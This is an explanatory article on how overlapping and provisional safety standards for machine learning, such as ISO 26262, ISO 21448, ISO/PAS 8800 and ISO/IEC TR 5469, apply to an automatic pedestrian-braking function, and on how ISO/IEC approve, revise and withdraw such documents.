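# Overlapping and provisional safety standards for machine learning, and how practitioners reconcile them

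## Why do several safety standards apply to one machine-learning product?

Machine learning is a way of making software by training a model on examples instead of writing out its rules. Manufacturers put trained models into products that can injure people, such as cars and medical devices, and each product usually falls under several safety standards. Separate committees wrote those standards at different times and for different purposes. Some of the newest are provisional, meaning their publishers expect to revise or withdraw them within a few years. An engineer who has to show that the product is safe must work out which standards apply and what to do when two of them address the same topic in different words.

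One example is a car that brakes for pedestrians. A camera behind the windscreen films the road, and a neural network trained on many labelled images picks out the people in each frame. If the car is about to hit one of them, the software applies the brakes without waiting for the driver. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe an open demonstrator of this kind, SMIRK, which pairs the camera with a radar and runs only in a simulator. They identified two hazards. SMIRK can miss a pedestrian, which may well be fatal, though the driver can still brake. It can also brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking"), which the driver has almost no chance to counteract.

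### Who writes standards

In the formal definition published by HZN, Croatia's national standards body, a standard is a consensus-based document, approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". Consensus here means that no important party maintains its opposition, but it does not require unanimity.

Most standards that matter for machine learning come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which handles electrical and electronic subjects. Their members are national bodies, such as ANSI in the United States and BSI in Britain. Committees of experts draft the standards, and the national bodies vote on them. Diab, who chairs the two organisations' joint AI committee, sums up the voting rule as "one country one vote".

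That joint committee, SC 42, first met in Beijing in April 2018. By September 2025 it had 49 participating countries and 26 observers, more than 800 experts, 40 published projects and 61 under way, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). SC 42 writes horizontal standards, which apply across industries. Other committees write sector standards, which apply to one industry. ISO lists the committees for vehicle electronics, medical devices and machinery among those that share documents with SC 42. SC 42 works more closely with an IEC subcommittee through a joint working group on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective functions working correctly, including when components fail.

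Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, have a joint committee, JTC 21, that is writing standards to support the EU AI Act. In the United States, several private bodies also publish standards. UL began with electrical products and now has a standard for autonomous vehicles. AAMI publishes standards for medical devices, and SAE International for vehicles. Experts from companies, government and universities sit on these US bodies' committees, and countries have no vote.

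### Kinds of standard

A terminology standard defines terms, as ISO/IEC 22989 does for AI. A management-system standard, such as ISO 9001 for quality or ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, covers how an organisation assigns responsibilities, decides which records to keep and corrects mistakes. A company can meet such a standard and still sell a poor braking system. Process standards set out the steps of developing a product, from the first hazard analysis to the last test. Product standards specify what the finished product must do, such as brake from a given speed without hitting a test dummy.

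Process and product standards differ partly in who assesses the risks. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, tells people who draft safety standards to decide this early. Either the drafting committee assesses known hazards in advance and writes the answer into the standard, or the manufacturer must assess the hazards of its own product. Regulators sometimes weigh one approach against the other. The May 2024 US rule on automatic braking (GovInfo text) has a heading on accepting documentation under process standards as an alternative to its false-braking requirements.

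ISO/IEC Guide 51 sets out a hierarchy meant to limit overlap between safety standards. Basic safety standards hold the general principles, group standards apply to a family of products, and product standards cover only what is specific to one product and refer to the broader standards for everything else. There would be little overlap to reconcile if every committee followed this plan.

### How a voluntary document comes to bind

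Under World Trade Organization rules, standards are voluntary and technical regulations are mandatory (Jean Monnet Program, 2025). The same rules oblige governments to base their regulations on relevant international standards, except where a standard would be ineffective or unsuitable, so much of the content of voluntary standards becomes law.

Automatic pedestrian braking is one product to which several standards apply. In May 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which is a regulation despite its name. It requires new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking that detects pedestrians in daylight and in darkness. For the test mannequin, NHTSA incorporated by reference ISO 19206-2:2018, a voluntary standard for pedestrian targets, rather than designing its own, according to a record kept by NIST, the US standards institute.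 The dashboard warning must also include a crash symbol from an SAE document, J2400, according to the text of the rule on eCFR. Incorporation by reference applies to a specific edition, so if ISO revises its pedestrian target, US law will still use the 2018 version until NHTSA amends the rule.

The regulation itself could still change. Carmakers must comply by September 2029, but their trade association has challenged the rule in court. In March 2026 the Department of Transportation told the court that it was preparing a proposal to allow two more years (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

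A regulator can also leave a standard voluntary and reward its use. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a list of standards it recognises, and a device maker can declare conformity with one as part of its evidence. In the EU, a harmonised standard is one that the European Commission requested and then cited in the Official Journal. A product that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

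Private parties can also make a standard binding. A carmaker can require its camera supplier by contract to follow ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, and the supplier then has to comply or lose the business. After an accident, a court deciding whether the manufacturer took reasonable care may look to a widely used standard for what careful manufacturers do. Compliance rarely settles such a case, but a company that ignored the standard will have to explain why.

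### Hazard, harm and risk

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment, and a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether anyone can still avoid the harm once it has begun. The last factor explains the attention to ghost braking in SMIRK. Borg and colleagues rated ghost braking as slightly less severe than missing a pedestrian, but a driver can do little about a car that has already braked hard.

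Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and what is tolerable depends on society's current values. A braking function can be safe in this sense even though a vehicle that uses it may one day hit somebody. Because the everyday meaning of "safety" can mislead, the guide recommends the term "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

Nearly every safety standard also uses the terms verification and validation. Verification means checking that a product meets its written requirements, and validation means checking that a product that meets them is safe enough in use. Borg and colleagues explain how this distinction works in ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without a fault. Developers verify the system against known hazardous scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. They validate it by looking for scenarios nobody had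 thought of, and they add each one they find to the known list. If either kind of test shows that too much risk remains, they change the function and repeat the process.

### Why machine learning strains the older standards

The older standards assumed that engineers write down what the software must do, build it, and check the result against that specification. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined the standard's first edition, published in 2011, and found that a trained component violates this assumption. A training set replaces the specification, and it is always incomplete.

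It also isn't clear that anyone could supply the missing specification of what a pedestrian is. Rules can capture part of it. For example, Salay and colleagues suggest the rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which would filter out some false detections. But people seem to learn categories like this partly from examples, which is the reason for using machine learning here.

The same analysis covered the standard's list of 75 software development techniques, 34 of which apply to individual software units. About 40% of those 34 did not apply to a trained model. A rule against using one variable name for several things, for instance, has no counterpart in a neural network. Many of the rest did apply, some with adaptation. Black-box tests, for example, check the software's outputs, so they work however the software was made. The objection to the old standard was therefore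 that it was incomplete, and Salay and colleagues proposed changing it rather than abandoning it.

Errors are a harder problem because the conventional practice of fixing every error that turns up fails for perception. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. It gives the example of a car that must detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and determine their position along the road to within one metre. Long enough testing will always find violations of this requirement. Engineers can make them rarer, but they can never be certain that a new combination of light, weather and clothing won't cause another.

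SMIRK's developers wrote an error rate into its requirements, where a traditional software engineer would have expected none. Within 50 metres, the network may miss up to 7% of pedestrians. A separate requirement limits how those misses may cluster. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the network may miss a pedestrian in no more than one image.

Such an error can occur without anything breaking. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, cites a case from ISO 21448 in which detection software ignores a skateboarder because skateboarders move faster than the walking pedestrians in the training data. The camera and processor work, and the code runs as intended. A shortcoming like this, in what the designers specified or the model learned, is usually called a functional insufficiency.

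Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that fine-tuning a model changes its weights, which makes earlier proofs about its behaviour obsolete. A supplier's validation of a general vision model therefore does not cover the versions that carmakers fine-tune from it.

ISO published a second edition of ISO 26262 in 2018, but the complaints have continued. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes it as designed around deterministic software. Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), although ISO 21448 has an annex section on machine learning.

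### The documents that reach one braking function

The committees left the old standards standing and put new documents beside them. A manufacturer selling the pedestrian-braking function in the United States could have to deal with all of these:

| Document | Question its drafters started from | Why it reaches the braking function |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | What if something fails? | The camera, processor or brake electronics can break, and the code can contain faults |
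| ISO 21448 | What if nothing fails and the function still falls short? | The network can overlook a person with every part in working order |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | What does AI change in a road vehicle? | A trained model helps decide when to brake |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | What does AI change in functional safety, in any industry? | The model sits inside a safety function |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Could somebody attack it? | An intruder could tamper with the software or its updates |
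| ISO/IEC 42001 | How does the organisation manage its AI? | The company develops an AI system |
| ISO 9001 | How does the organisation manage quality? | Safety evidence depends on orderly records and traceable changes |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | What do the AI terms mean? | Engineers and assessors need a common vocabulary |
| ISO/TS 5083 and ANSI/UL 4600 | Is a car that drives itself safe? | They matter if the function becomes part of an automated driving system |
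| FMVSS 127 (a regulation) | Does the car stop in the test? | US law requires it, and brings in ISO 19206-2 and SAE J2400 |

If the car fails to brake for a person on a skateboard, the relevant standards depend on the cause. If a memory fault in the processor lost the image, the failure falls under ISO 26262. If the training images included too few skateboarders, it falls under ISO 21448, and also under ISO/PAS 8800 because the gap is in a model's training data. If an intruder altered the software, ISO/SAE 21434 applies, because ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks. If drivers had reported missed skateboarders for months but nobody at the company was assigned to read the reports, that is the kind of failure management-system standards are meant to prevent. The manufacturer has to guard against all of these causes in advance, in a single design, with one set of tests and often the same engineers.

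Different standards can also apply to different parts of the same product. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates battery charge, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the trained model and ISO 26262 to an ordinary pre-processing step, even where both belong to the same AI system. In the braking function, ISO 26262 would then cover the code that crops and rescales the camera image, and ISO/PAS 8800 would cover the network that processes it.

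Timing made the overlap worse. The scheme in ISO/IEC Guide 51 works when a sector committee has a finished general document to refer to. Slides in *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) show that in March 2023 the general report on AI and functional safety had not yet appeared, but the vehicle committees were already drafting ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083. ISO/TS 5083 and ISO 21448 each had their own annex on AI. A carmaker can therefore find guidance on machine learning in at least four documents.

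At BMW, Werling and colleagues encountered redundant work where the standards overlap and, in some cases, possible gaps in responsibility between them. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* reviews several of these documents and concludes that even together they do not fully cover the known weaknesses of deep neural networks.

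## What makes a standard provisional, and how is it replaced?

An engineer can tell from the letters in a name like ISO/PAS 8800 or ISO/TS 5083 what kind of vote the document passed and whether it can contain requirements. Full International Standards have no extra letters. A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) meets an urgent need and has a limited life. A Technical Specification (TS) can set requirements on a subject that isn't ready for a full standard. A Technical Report (TR) contains only information, so nobody can conform to one. "Provisional standard" is a convenient name for the last three, though ISO and IEC do not use it. They publish such documents before full consensus, or expect to replace them soon.

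### From proposal to publication

The procedure comes from the ISO/IEC Directives, which ISO/IEC (2026) reissued as a single rulebook for both organisations, effective 5 October 2026.

A new International Standard begins with a proposal, typically from a national body or a committee. The proposal needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members that vote. P-members are the national bodies that have agreed to participate actively in the committee concerned. At least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must also nominate experts to do the work. A working group then writes a draft, and the committee comments on it until its leaders have heard any sustained objections and judge that there is consensus.

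Every national body then has 12 weeks to vote on what is now the enquiry draft. The draft passes if two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. If the working group makes technical changes after this vote, the national bodies normally vote again for six weeks on a final draft, with the same thresholds. A project has 36 months to reach this last stage, which can be extended once by up to a year. If it misses the deadline, the central office cancels it automatically.

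Provisional documents go through fewer stages than full standards. A committee can start a PAS or a TR by simple majority, but a TS needs the same proposal vote as a full standard. Each then needs only one eight-week ballot before publication, with no separate enquiry stage.

| | PAS | TS | TR | International Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When a committee may use it | Urgent market need | Subject still developing, or a draft standard that failed its ballot | Background information, or the reasons for requirements elsewhere | Subject ready for full agreement |
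| Vote needed to publish | Simple majority of P-members voting | Two-thirds of P-members voting | Simple majority of P-members voting | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Can it set requirements? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Latest date for first review | Before its life ends | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Maximum life | 6 years | None | None | None |

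If 20 P-members vote and nobody else does, 11 votes in favour are enough to publish a PAS or a TR, and a TS needs 14. A full standard needs 15, because no more than a quarter of the votes can be against it. A draft standard that fails with 14 votes to six can therefore still be published as a TS, which the Directives expressly allow. Until October 2026, a failed draft could also become a PAS. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, told ISO's committees that this option was ending.

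Some of the overlap between standards is deliberate. ISO and IEC allow competing PASs on the same subject, and competing TSs that offer different technical solutions, as long as none conflicts with an existing International Standard. Presumably the aim is to learn from experience which approach should become the full standard. In the meantime, users have to choose one or comply with both. One ISO subcommittee published ISO/PAS 8800 and, four months later, ISO/TS 5083 with its AI annex. The annex is only informative, so the two documents don't impose competing requirements, but an engineer still has to read both.

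The voting rules and lifetimes in the table do not apply to a PAS from Britain's BSI, which is a different instrument. An outside organisation normally commissions and pays for it, and there is no international ballot.

### Review, conversion and withdrawal

ISO and IEC are also changing how they maintain published documents, but the rules in ISO/IEC (2024) still govern reviews until May 2027. Under those rules, an ISO committee reviews an International Standard within five years and a TS or PAS within three. The committee can confirm, revise or withdraw the document, or convert a TS or PAS into an International Standard. Conversion usually starts at the enquiry vote, skipping the earlier steps. An ISO PAS is valid for three years and can be extended once, by up to three more. An IEC PAS is valid for two years and can be extended once, by up to two more. If the committee has not converted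 a PAS into another kind of document by the time it expires, the publisher withdraws it automatically.

From 1 May 2027, every document will have a stability date, the year until which its committee expects to leave it unchanged. The six-year limit on a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) stays and now covers IEC as well. The 2024 rules recommended a six-year maximum for a Technical Specification (TS), but the new edition sets no maximum. A committee can confirm a TS any number of times, for up to 12 years each time, so a company that treats one as a stopgap may still be using the same text decades later.

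### Three road-vehicle documents and their successors

ISO/PAS 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, dealt with harm caused by cars in which nothing has broken. ISO published the 54-page document in January 2019. National bodies voted on a draft of the full standard from January to April 2021. On 30 June 2022, ISO published the full standard as ISO 21448 and withdrew the PAS.

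The full standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), has 181 pages, and its foreword lists the main changes. The committee widened the scope to include all levels of driving automation, added a clause on the period after customers start using the function, and reworked the definitions, partly to clarify how a hazard arises. A carmaker that had followed the PAS closely therefore had to recheck terms in its existing analyses and organise new activities. ISO marked the full standard for revision on 14 October 2025 and has a project open for the next edition.

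ISO/TR 4804, on automated driving, dates from December 2020. As a Technical Report, it contained no requirements that a company could be held to. ISO published its replacement, ISO/TS 5083, more than four years later, on 29 April 2025. The comment period on the committee's draft had closed in July 2023, and the draft for the final ballot is dated November 2024. The foreword to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) lists the changes as a fully revised scope, links to cybersecurity and more material on AI safety. The most important change for users is that the new document contains requirements, so a company can claim to meet it and an assessor can dispute that claim.

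ISO made ISO/TS 5083 easier to adopt by exempting any system that was already in operation or under development when it was published. But by 1 December 2025, seven months after publication, ISO had marked this document for revision too. The successor project is for another Technical Specification, so a full International Standard on the subject is still some way off.

ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, is the most recent case. Work on it began on 10 September 2021, according to *Road vehicles*, a project record from DIN, the German standards body. Two weeks later ISO described the plan to GRVA, the UN working party that prepares regulations for automated vehicles, and GRVA agreed to receive updates. The committee had a draft for ballot in August 2024, and ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) on 13 December. Although a PAS is meant to be quick to produce,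 this one took 39 months, nearly as long as ISO took to turn the PAS on harm without faults into a full standard.

Under the 2024 Directives, the first three years of ISO/PAS 8800 end on 13 December 2027, and the committee would have to decide before then whether to extend, convert or withdraw it. The new rules on reviews take effect in May 2027, before that deadline. Under either set of rules, ISO/PAS 8800 cannot last beyond December 2030.

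ISO marked the PAS for revision on 10 February 2026, 14 months after publication and ahead of the deadline. At that point the committee planned two more PASs, one for definitions and one for general requirements. In March, however, it resubmitted the definitions as a full International Standard, and ISO's proposed PAS for requirements, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, was abandoned on 16 March.

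ISO has had two International Standard projects in its programme since 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms for a series, and *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning. The PAS covers risks from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements, but the new projects' scopes refer only to "AI errors". The drafters may still restore the three categories, but if they don't, companies that organised their hazard analyses around them will have to translate those analyses into the new terms.

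The two projects have until October 2029 to reach the final ballot, or until October 2030 with the extension. Preparing the final draft, voting on it and publishing the result can take another 24 weeks. A project that used the full extension could therefore publish in March 2031, after the PAS had expired. The committee could cover the gap by converting the PAS into a TS.

Meanwhile, the same working group is producing more guidance on the PAS. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists a Technical Report that the group began in June 2026, four months after ISO marked the PAS for revision. The report could still help companies that have to use the PAS until 2030. By writing it, the group will also learn where the PAS is hard to apply, in time to tell the people drafting the replacement, who belong to the same subcommittee.

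### When a replacement takes effect

A new edition of a standard does not automatically replace the old one in existing citations. Under the rule in ISO 21448, a citation that includes a year refers only to that edition, and one without a year refers to the latest edition, including any amendments.

ISO 21448 uses definitions from ISO 26262-1, the vocabulary part of the functional-safety standard, and cites it without a year. If ISO publishes a new edition of that vocabulary, the new definitions will apply within ISO 21448 at once, without a vote to change ISO 21448. By contrast, the US rule on pedestrian braking cites a specific edition of its pedestrian-target standard, from 2018.

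Contracts can also cite a standard with or without its year. If a carmaker's contract names "ISO/PAS 21448:2019", the supplier still has to follow that text, even though ISO withdrew it in 2022. Leaving out the year keeps the contract current, but it also lets a standards committee change what the supplier has to deliver, and the supplier may have no seat on that committee.

Leaving the year out of a reference helps less with provisional documents, because the replacement often has a new name. ISO/TR 4804 became ISO/TS 5083, and ISO/PAS 8800 is about to become a series with at least two parts. A contract that cites "ISO/PAS 8800" without a year probably would not cover ISO 8800-2, which will be a different document with a different scope. Somebody has to notice the change and rewrite the reference. Where ISO and IEC cite each other's standards, the 2024 Directives make the citing body responsible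 for this. ISO/TS 5083 will need the same kind of update, because it takes its levels of driving automation from ISO/SAE PAS 22736, and a PAS has a limited life.

### Using a document before it is finished

Companies and governments start using provisional documents long before the full standard exists. One route is national adoption, since any member of ISO or IEC may republish any of their documents as a national standard. BSI did this with ISO 21448, the full standard on harm that occurs without faults. *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the BSI version, is identical and came out six days later. India adopted ISO/IEC TR 5469, the general report on AI and functional safety, as an Indian Standard, although the text is still a report and contains no requirements.

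Supplier contracts are probably the more powerful route, because once a carmaker's contract requires ISO/PAS 8800, the PAS binds the supplier as firmly as a full standard would, regardless of the majority that approved it.

Certification companies respond to this demand by selling training, assessments and certificates for a new PAS. ISO itself does not certify anyone. Suppose a certifier awards a certificate against ISO/PAS 8800:2024 to the supplier of a pedestrian-detection network. Its assessors have examined something specific, perhaps the supplier's development process or one release of the software, and concluded that it met the requirements of that edition. A carmaker may not have the staff to examine the supplier's records itself, so it can reasonably value an outsider's assessment.

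The certificate is not a legal approval, and it gives no figure for how many pedestrians the network misses. It also depends more than usual on the certifier's judgement, because ISO/PAS 8800 covers the general principles of machine learning but not the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks. Where the PAS gives no criteria, assessors must apply their own, and another certifier's may be stricter. A buyer should therefore ask for the assessment report as well as the certificate, and check which edition of the PAS and which version of the product it covers. The supplier will need another assessment when the new series replaces the PAS. A certificate of conformity to a Technical Report would make no sense, because the report has no requirements to meet.

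### Should committees publish early?

ISO/IEC "strongly" encourage committees to consider intermediate documents, and the car industry's experience shows why. Manufacturers were already selling driver-assistance functions that could cause harm even when no part had failed. Without the 2019 PAS, they would have had no common ISO text on the problem until mid-2022, and a camera supplier with five customers might have had to satisfy five different in-house methods.

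Early publication also lets engineers try a text on real products before a committee turns it into a full standard. The changes made in ISO 21448 are consistent with this, but the foreword does not give the reasons for them. Users of the PAS may have found that it needed a clause on cars already on the road, but the national bodies that commented on the 2021 draft might have asked for the same clause even without the PAS.

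An early document can, however, seem more authoritative than its ballot justifies. A PAS can pass by eleven votes to nine, but its cover still carries ISO's name, and a salesperson may leave out "PAS" when describing a product. To prevent such confusion, ISO prints the document type on the cover and explains in the foreword to ISO 21448 that different types have different approval criteria. ISO (2021) also warned recipients of the 2021 draft not to call it an International Standard before publication. These labels help people who open the document but do little for a customer who sees only a certificate or a line in a brochure.

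There is also a risk of lock-in, because once companies have trained staff, bought tools and written contracts around the first version, their experts on the committee have a reason to defend it, even if it was a poor choice. The rule that allows competing documents helps a little, since another group can publish an alternative. ISO 21448 is mildly reassuring too, because the committee reworked its definitions three years after the PAS came out.

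That willingness to change the text leads to the opposite complaint, that users have to redo their work with every version. Changes in vocabulary create especially large amounts of work because the same terms appear in hazard analyses, test plans and contracts. ISO marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision only seven months after publication, which gives companies good reason to hesitate before rebuilding their procedures around it. Committees can reduce the work by exempting existing designs, as ISO/TS 5083 does. Waiting for a full standard would not have avoided the problem, because even ISO 21448, which went through the complete procedure, was due for revision little more than three years after publication.

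The case for publishing early looks stronger while machine learning is changing this fast, provided that the document expires. A deadline forces the committee to reconsider its first attempt, even if many companies have grown used to it. This argument holds for a PAS but is much weaker for a TS now that ISO and IEC have dropped the recommended six-year limit.

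## What do the general AI standards require?

The standards for cars and medical devices draw on a few documents that apply in any industry. Some of these cover a product and its protective functions, and others cover the organisation that develops it. Only one of them, IEC 61508, contains numerical safety targets.

| Document | What it provides | Organisation or product? | Safety threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
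| IEC 61508 | Requirements for electronic systems that perform safety functions | Product, and the process of developing it | Failure rates at four levels |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Information on using AI in or around safety functions | Product | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (in development) | Requirements on the same subject | Product | None in its stated scope |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Definitions of AI terms | Neither | None |
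| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on managing AI risks | Organisation | None |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance on managing AI risks | Organisation, for each of its AI systems | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for an AI management system | Organisation | None |

### IEC 61508, the parent standard

IEC 61508 is the basic functional-safety standard for electronic systems, including their software. Its central term, the safety function, means a function that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. For example, a circuit that halts a press when a hand gets too close performs a safety function. According to *AI at work* (2021), committees derived standards for machinery (IEC 62061) and the process industry (IEC 61511) from IEC 61508. ISO 26262 adapts it for cars.

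Developers give each safety function one of four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), depending on how much it has to reduce the risk. A function in frequent use must average less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at SIL 1, and less than one per 100 million hours at SIL 4. Engineers can calculate such rates for parts that wear out, but not for software mistakes, which are present in every copy from the start. The standard therefore lists software development techniques and recommends more of them at higher levels.

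One entry in that list, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", mentions AI. It concerns AI that corrects faults in a running system, which is not what a pedestrian detector does. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads the entry too broadly, taking it to mean that the 2010 edition does not recommend AI in general at SIL 2 or above, because AI may make software harder to understand, predict and test. A developer can still use a technique that is "not recommended" by giving reasons that the assessor accepts. Even so, the discouragement spread to other industries' standards. The paper identifies only one safety standard that allowed AI, ISO 26262, which did so only because it did not mention AI.

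The AI committee's own guidance was no more helpful at first. *AI at work* points out that the committee's 2020 report on trustworthy AI, ISO/IEC TR 24028, referred developers of safety-critical functions to conventional devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when someone interrupts a beam. Developers who wanted a neural network to perform the safety function itself had little guidance to follow.

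### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI

ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in 2024 to help with this. India's edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), has the identical text. It describes three uses of AI:

- AI performs the safety function, as when a neural network stops a warehouse robot that is about to hit someone.
- A conventional safety function protects people from equipment that AI controls, as when a light barrier cuts the power to a robot arm.
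- Engineers use AI to design and develop a safety function, which may itself contain no AI.

All three involve protective functions, which in IEC 61508 are the second choice for reducing a risk, after designing the hazard out and before warning the user. TR 5469 has no method for AI in the other two.

Its drafters offer an example of a classification scheme with two ratings. The first, the usage level, describes how closely the AI is involved in the safety function. In a car, the levels could apply as follows:

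| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network detects a pedestrian and triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions | A network checks whether the camera lens is dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | An AI tool writes the code that decides when to brake |
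| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | An AI tool sorts recordings for the test team |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Cruise control slows near crossings, so emergency braking is needed less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A voice assistant runs on a separate computer |

The second rating, the technology class, depends on whether engineers know how to develop and check the AI. In Class I, existing functional-safety standards are enough. In Class II they are not, but developers can identify additional methods that close the gap. In Class III, no known methods close it.

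Existing methods suffice for Class I at every usage level, and for every class at Level D, where the AI cannot interfere with the safety function. For Class II at Levels A1 to C, developers must combine existing methods with further requirements suited to the application. For Class III at those levels, the drafters knew of no adequate approach in 2024. A model must finish learning during development unless it is used at Level D, where it may continue learning in operation.

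A single component can contain parts that belong to different classes. The libraries that run a neural network are ordinary code, which engineers can review under IEC 61508, so they belong to Class I. The trained model that runs on them is more likely to be Class II or III. Its class also depends on the state of research, so an unchanged model can move from Class III to Class II if somebody invents a better way to test it.

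People can also disagree about the usage level. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes software that predicts how leaked hydrogen will spread and shows the result to operators. A separate emergency shutdown system, built on conventional logic, performs the safety function, so the developers rate the AI at Level D, which lets them update the model while it is in use. An assessor could argue for Level C, since TR 5469's example of that level is AI that changes how often the safety system has to act, and operators who see a reassuring prediction might let a leak continue until the shutdown system triggers. At Level C, the model could no longer learn in operation, and its technology class would start to matter.

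An annex in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition covers how each software technique in IEC 61508 applies to AI. Most still work for the ordinary code around a model, but some reveal little about the model itself. For example, IEC 61508 recommends tests that run every branch of a program. Neural networks typically have no branching statements, so one image can run nearly all of the code while leaving almost everything the network has learned untested.

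Fixes are also harder to check. In conventional software, engineers usually design protective measures that don't interfere with each other, so they can test each one separately. They can't separate the effects of training data this way. If they add night-time images so that the network misses fewer pedestrians, they may also change how often it brakes for shadows at midday.

### Rating the pedestrian-braking network

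TR 5469 contains a worked example that closely resembles the pedestrian-braking function. A camera sends images to a deep neural network, monitors check the camera and the network, and the car can brake automatically. TR 5469 rates the network at Level A1 because it is part of a safety-related system that can make decisions without a person. The network in SMIRK, the open demonstrator, would get the same rating.

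The code that crops and rescales the images is Class I. The network is not, because nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. To decide between Class II and Class III, the drafters list seven properties that the developer has to examine:

- Specifiability: can anyone specify how a pedestrian appears in an image?
- Interpretability: can engineers gain insight into how the network works?
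- Generalisation: does it cope with scenes that fall between its training examples?
- Domain shift: is it still operating in the conditions it was trained for?
- Robustness: can a small change to the image change the result?
- Diversity: if a second network serves as a check, is it different enough from the first?
- Confidence: how should the system use the network's confidence scores?

The developer then relates each property to one or more of three stages: collecting data, training the model and producing outputs. For each stage, the developer chooses methods and decides what result would be acceptable. In the drafters' example for specifiability, two people label every image independently and a third relabels a random 10%. The results contribute to an overall argument. This is often an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated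 use.

The drafters conclude that methods are available for these properties, so the network is Class II. At Level A1, this means the developer can use it under the existing standards plus a set of additional requirements. The manufacturer can retrain the network on images from customers' cars, but only offline, and must then verify the new version.

A rating of A1 and Class II means that there is a way to argue that the network is safe, whether or not anyone has succeeded in doing so. TR 5469 sets no limit on how many pedestrians a network may miss, so an assessor could not use it to decide whether SMIRK's limit of 7% within 50 metres is acceptable. The rating doesn't reflect the severity of an accident either. Another example in the document, a warehouse robot that uses a neural network to stop for obstacles, is also A1 and Class II, although a car at motorway speed can do far more damage.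 The hazard analysis that IEC 61508 or ISO 26262 requires accounts for severity.

Developers also need to adapt the examples to their own product. The sample specification for the training data covers different roads and weather conditions, but only in daytime. A manufacturer that copied it would have no night-time images for a function that US law will require to work in darkness.

The manufacturer could try to avoid Level A1 by giving the safety function to a conventional system and using the network only for comfort. This works well for a robot arm behind a light barrier, because the barrier only has to detect that something has crossed the beam, and the arm can safely stop whatever it was. But a car's safety function includes the network because it has to tell people from harmless objects. Braking hard for every obstacle on the radar would cause the ghost braking that SMIRK's developers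 identified as a hazard.

### ISO/IEC TS 22440 and the next IEC 61508

ISO and IEC are developing requirements on the same subject as TR 5469 in a Technical Specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It began as a single document, but on 6 May 2024 ISO/IEC deleted that project and registered a new one for Part 1. Part 1 will set the requirements, Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 will give examples. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2, a joint working group of SC 42 and IEC's functional-safety subcommittee is drafting the series.

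The series covers the three uses in TR 5469 and extends the third to include AI that verifies safety functions, so a company that uses an AI model to test its braking software will come within the scope. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project record for Part 1, describes Part 1 as intended for use with the applicable functional-safety standards, so targets for failure rates will presumably still come from those standards.

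According to ISO/IEC records, the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, still listed the whole series as under development. There is no sign of publication since then.

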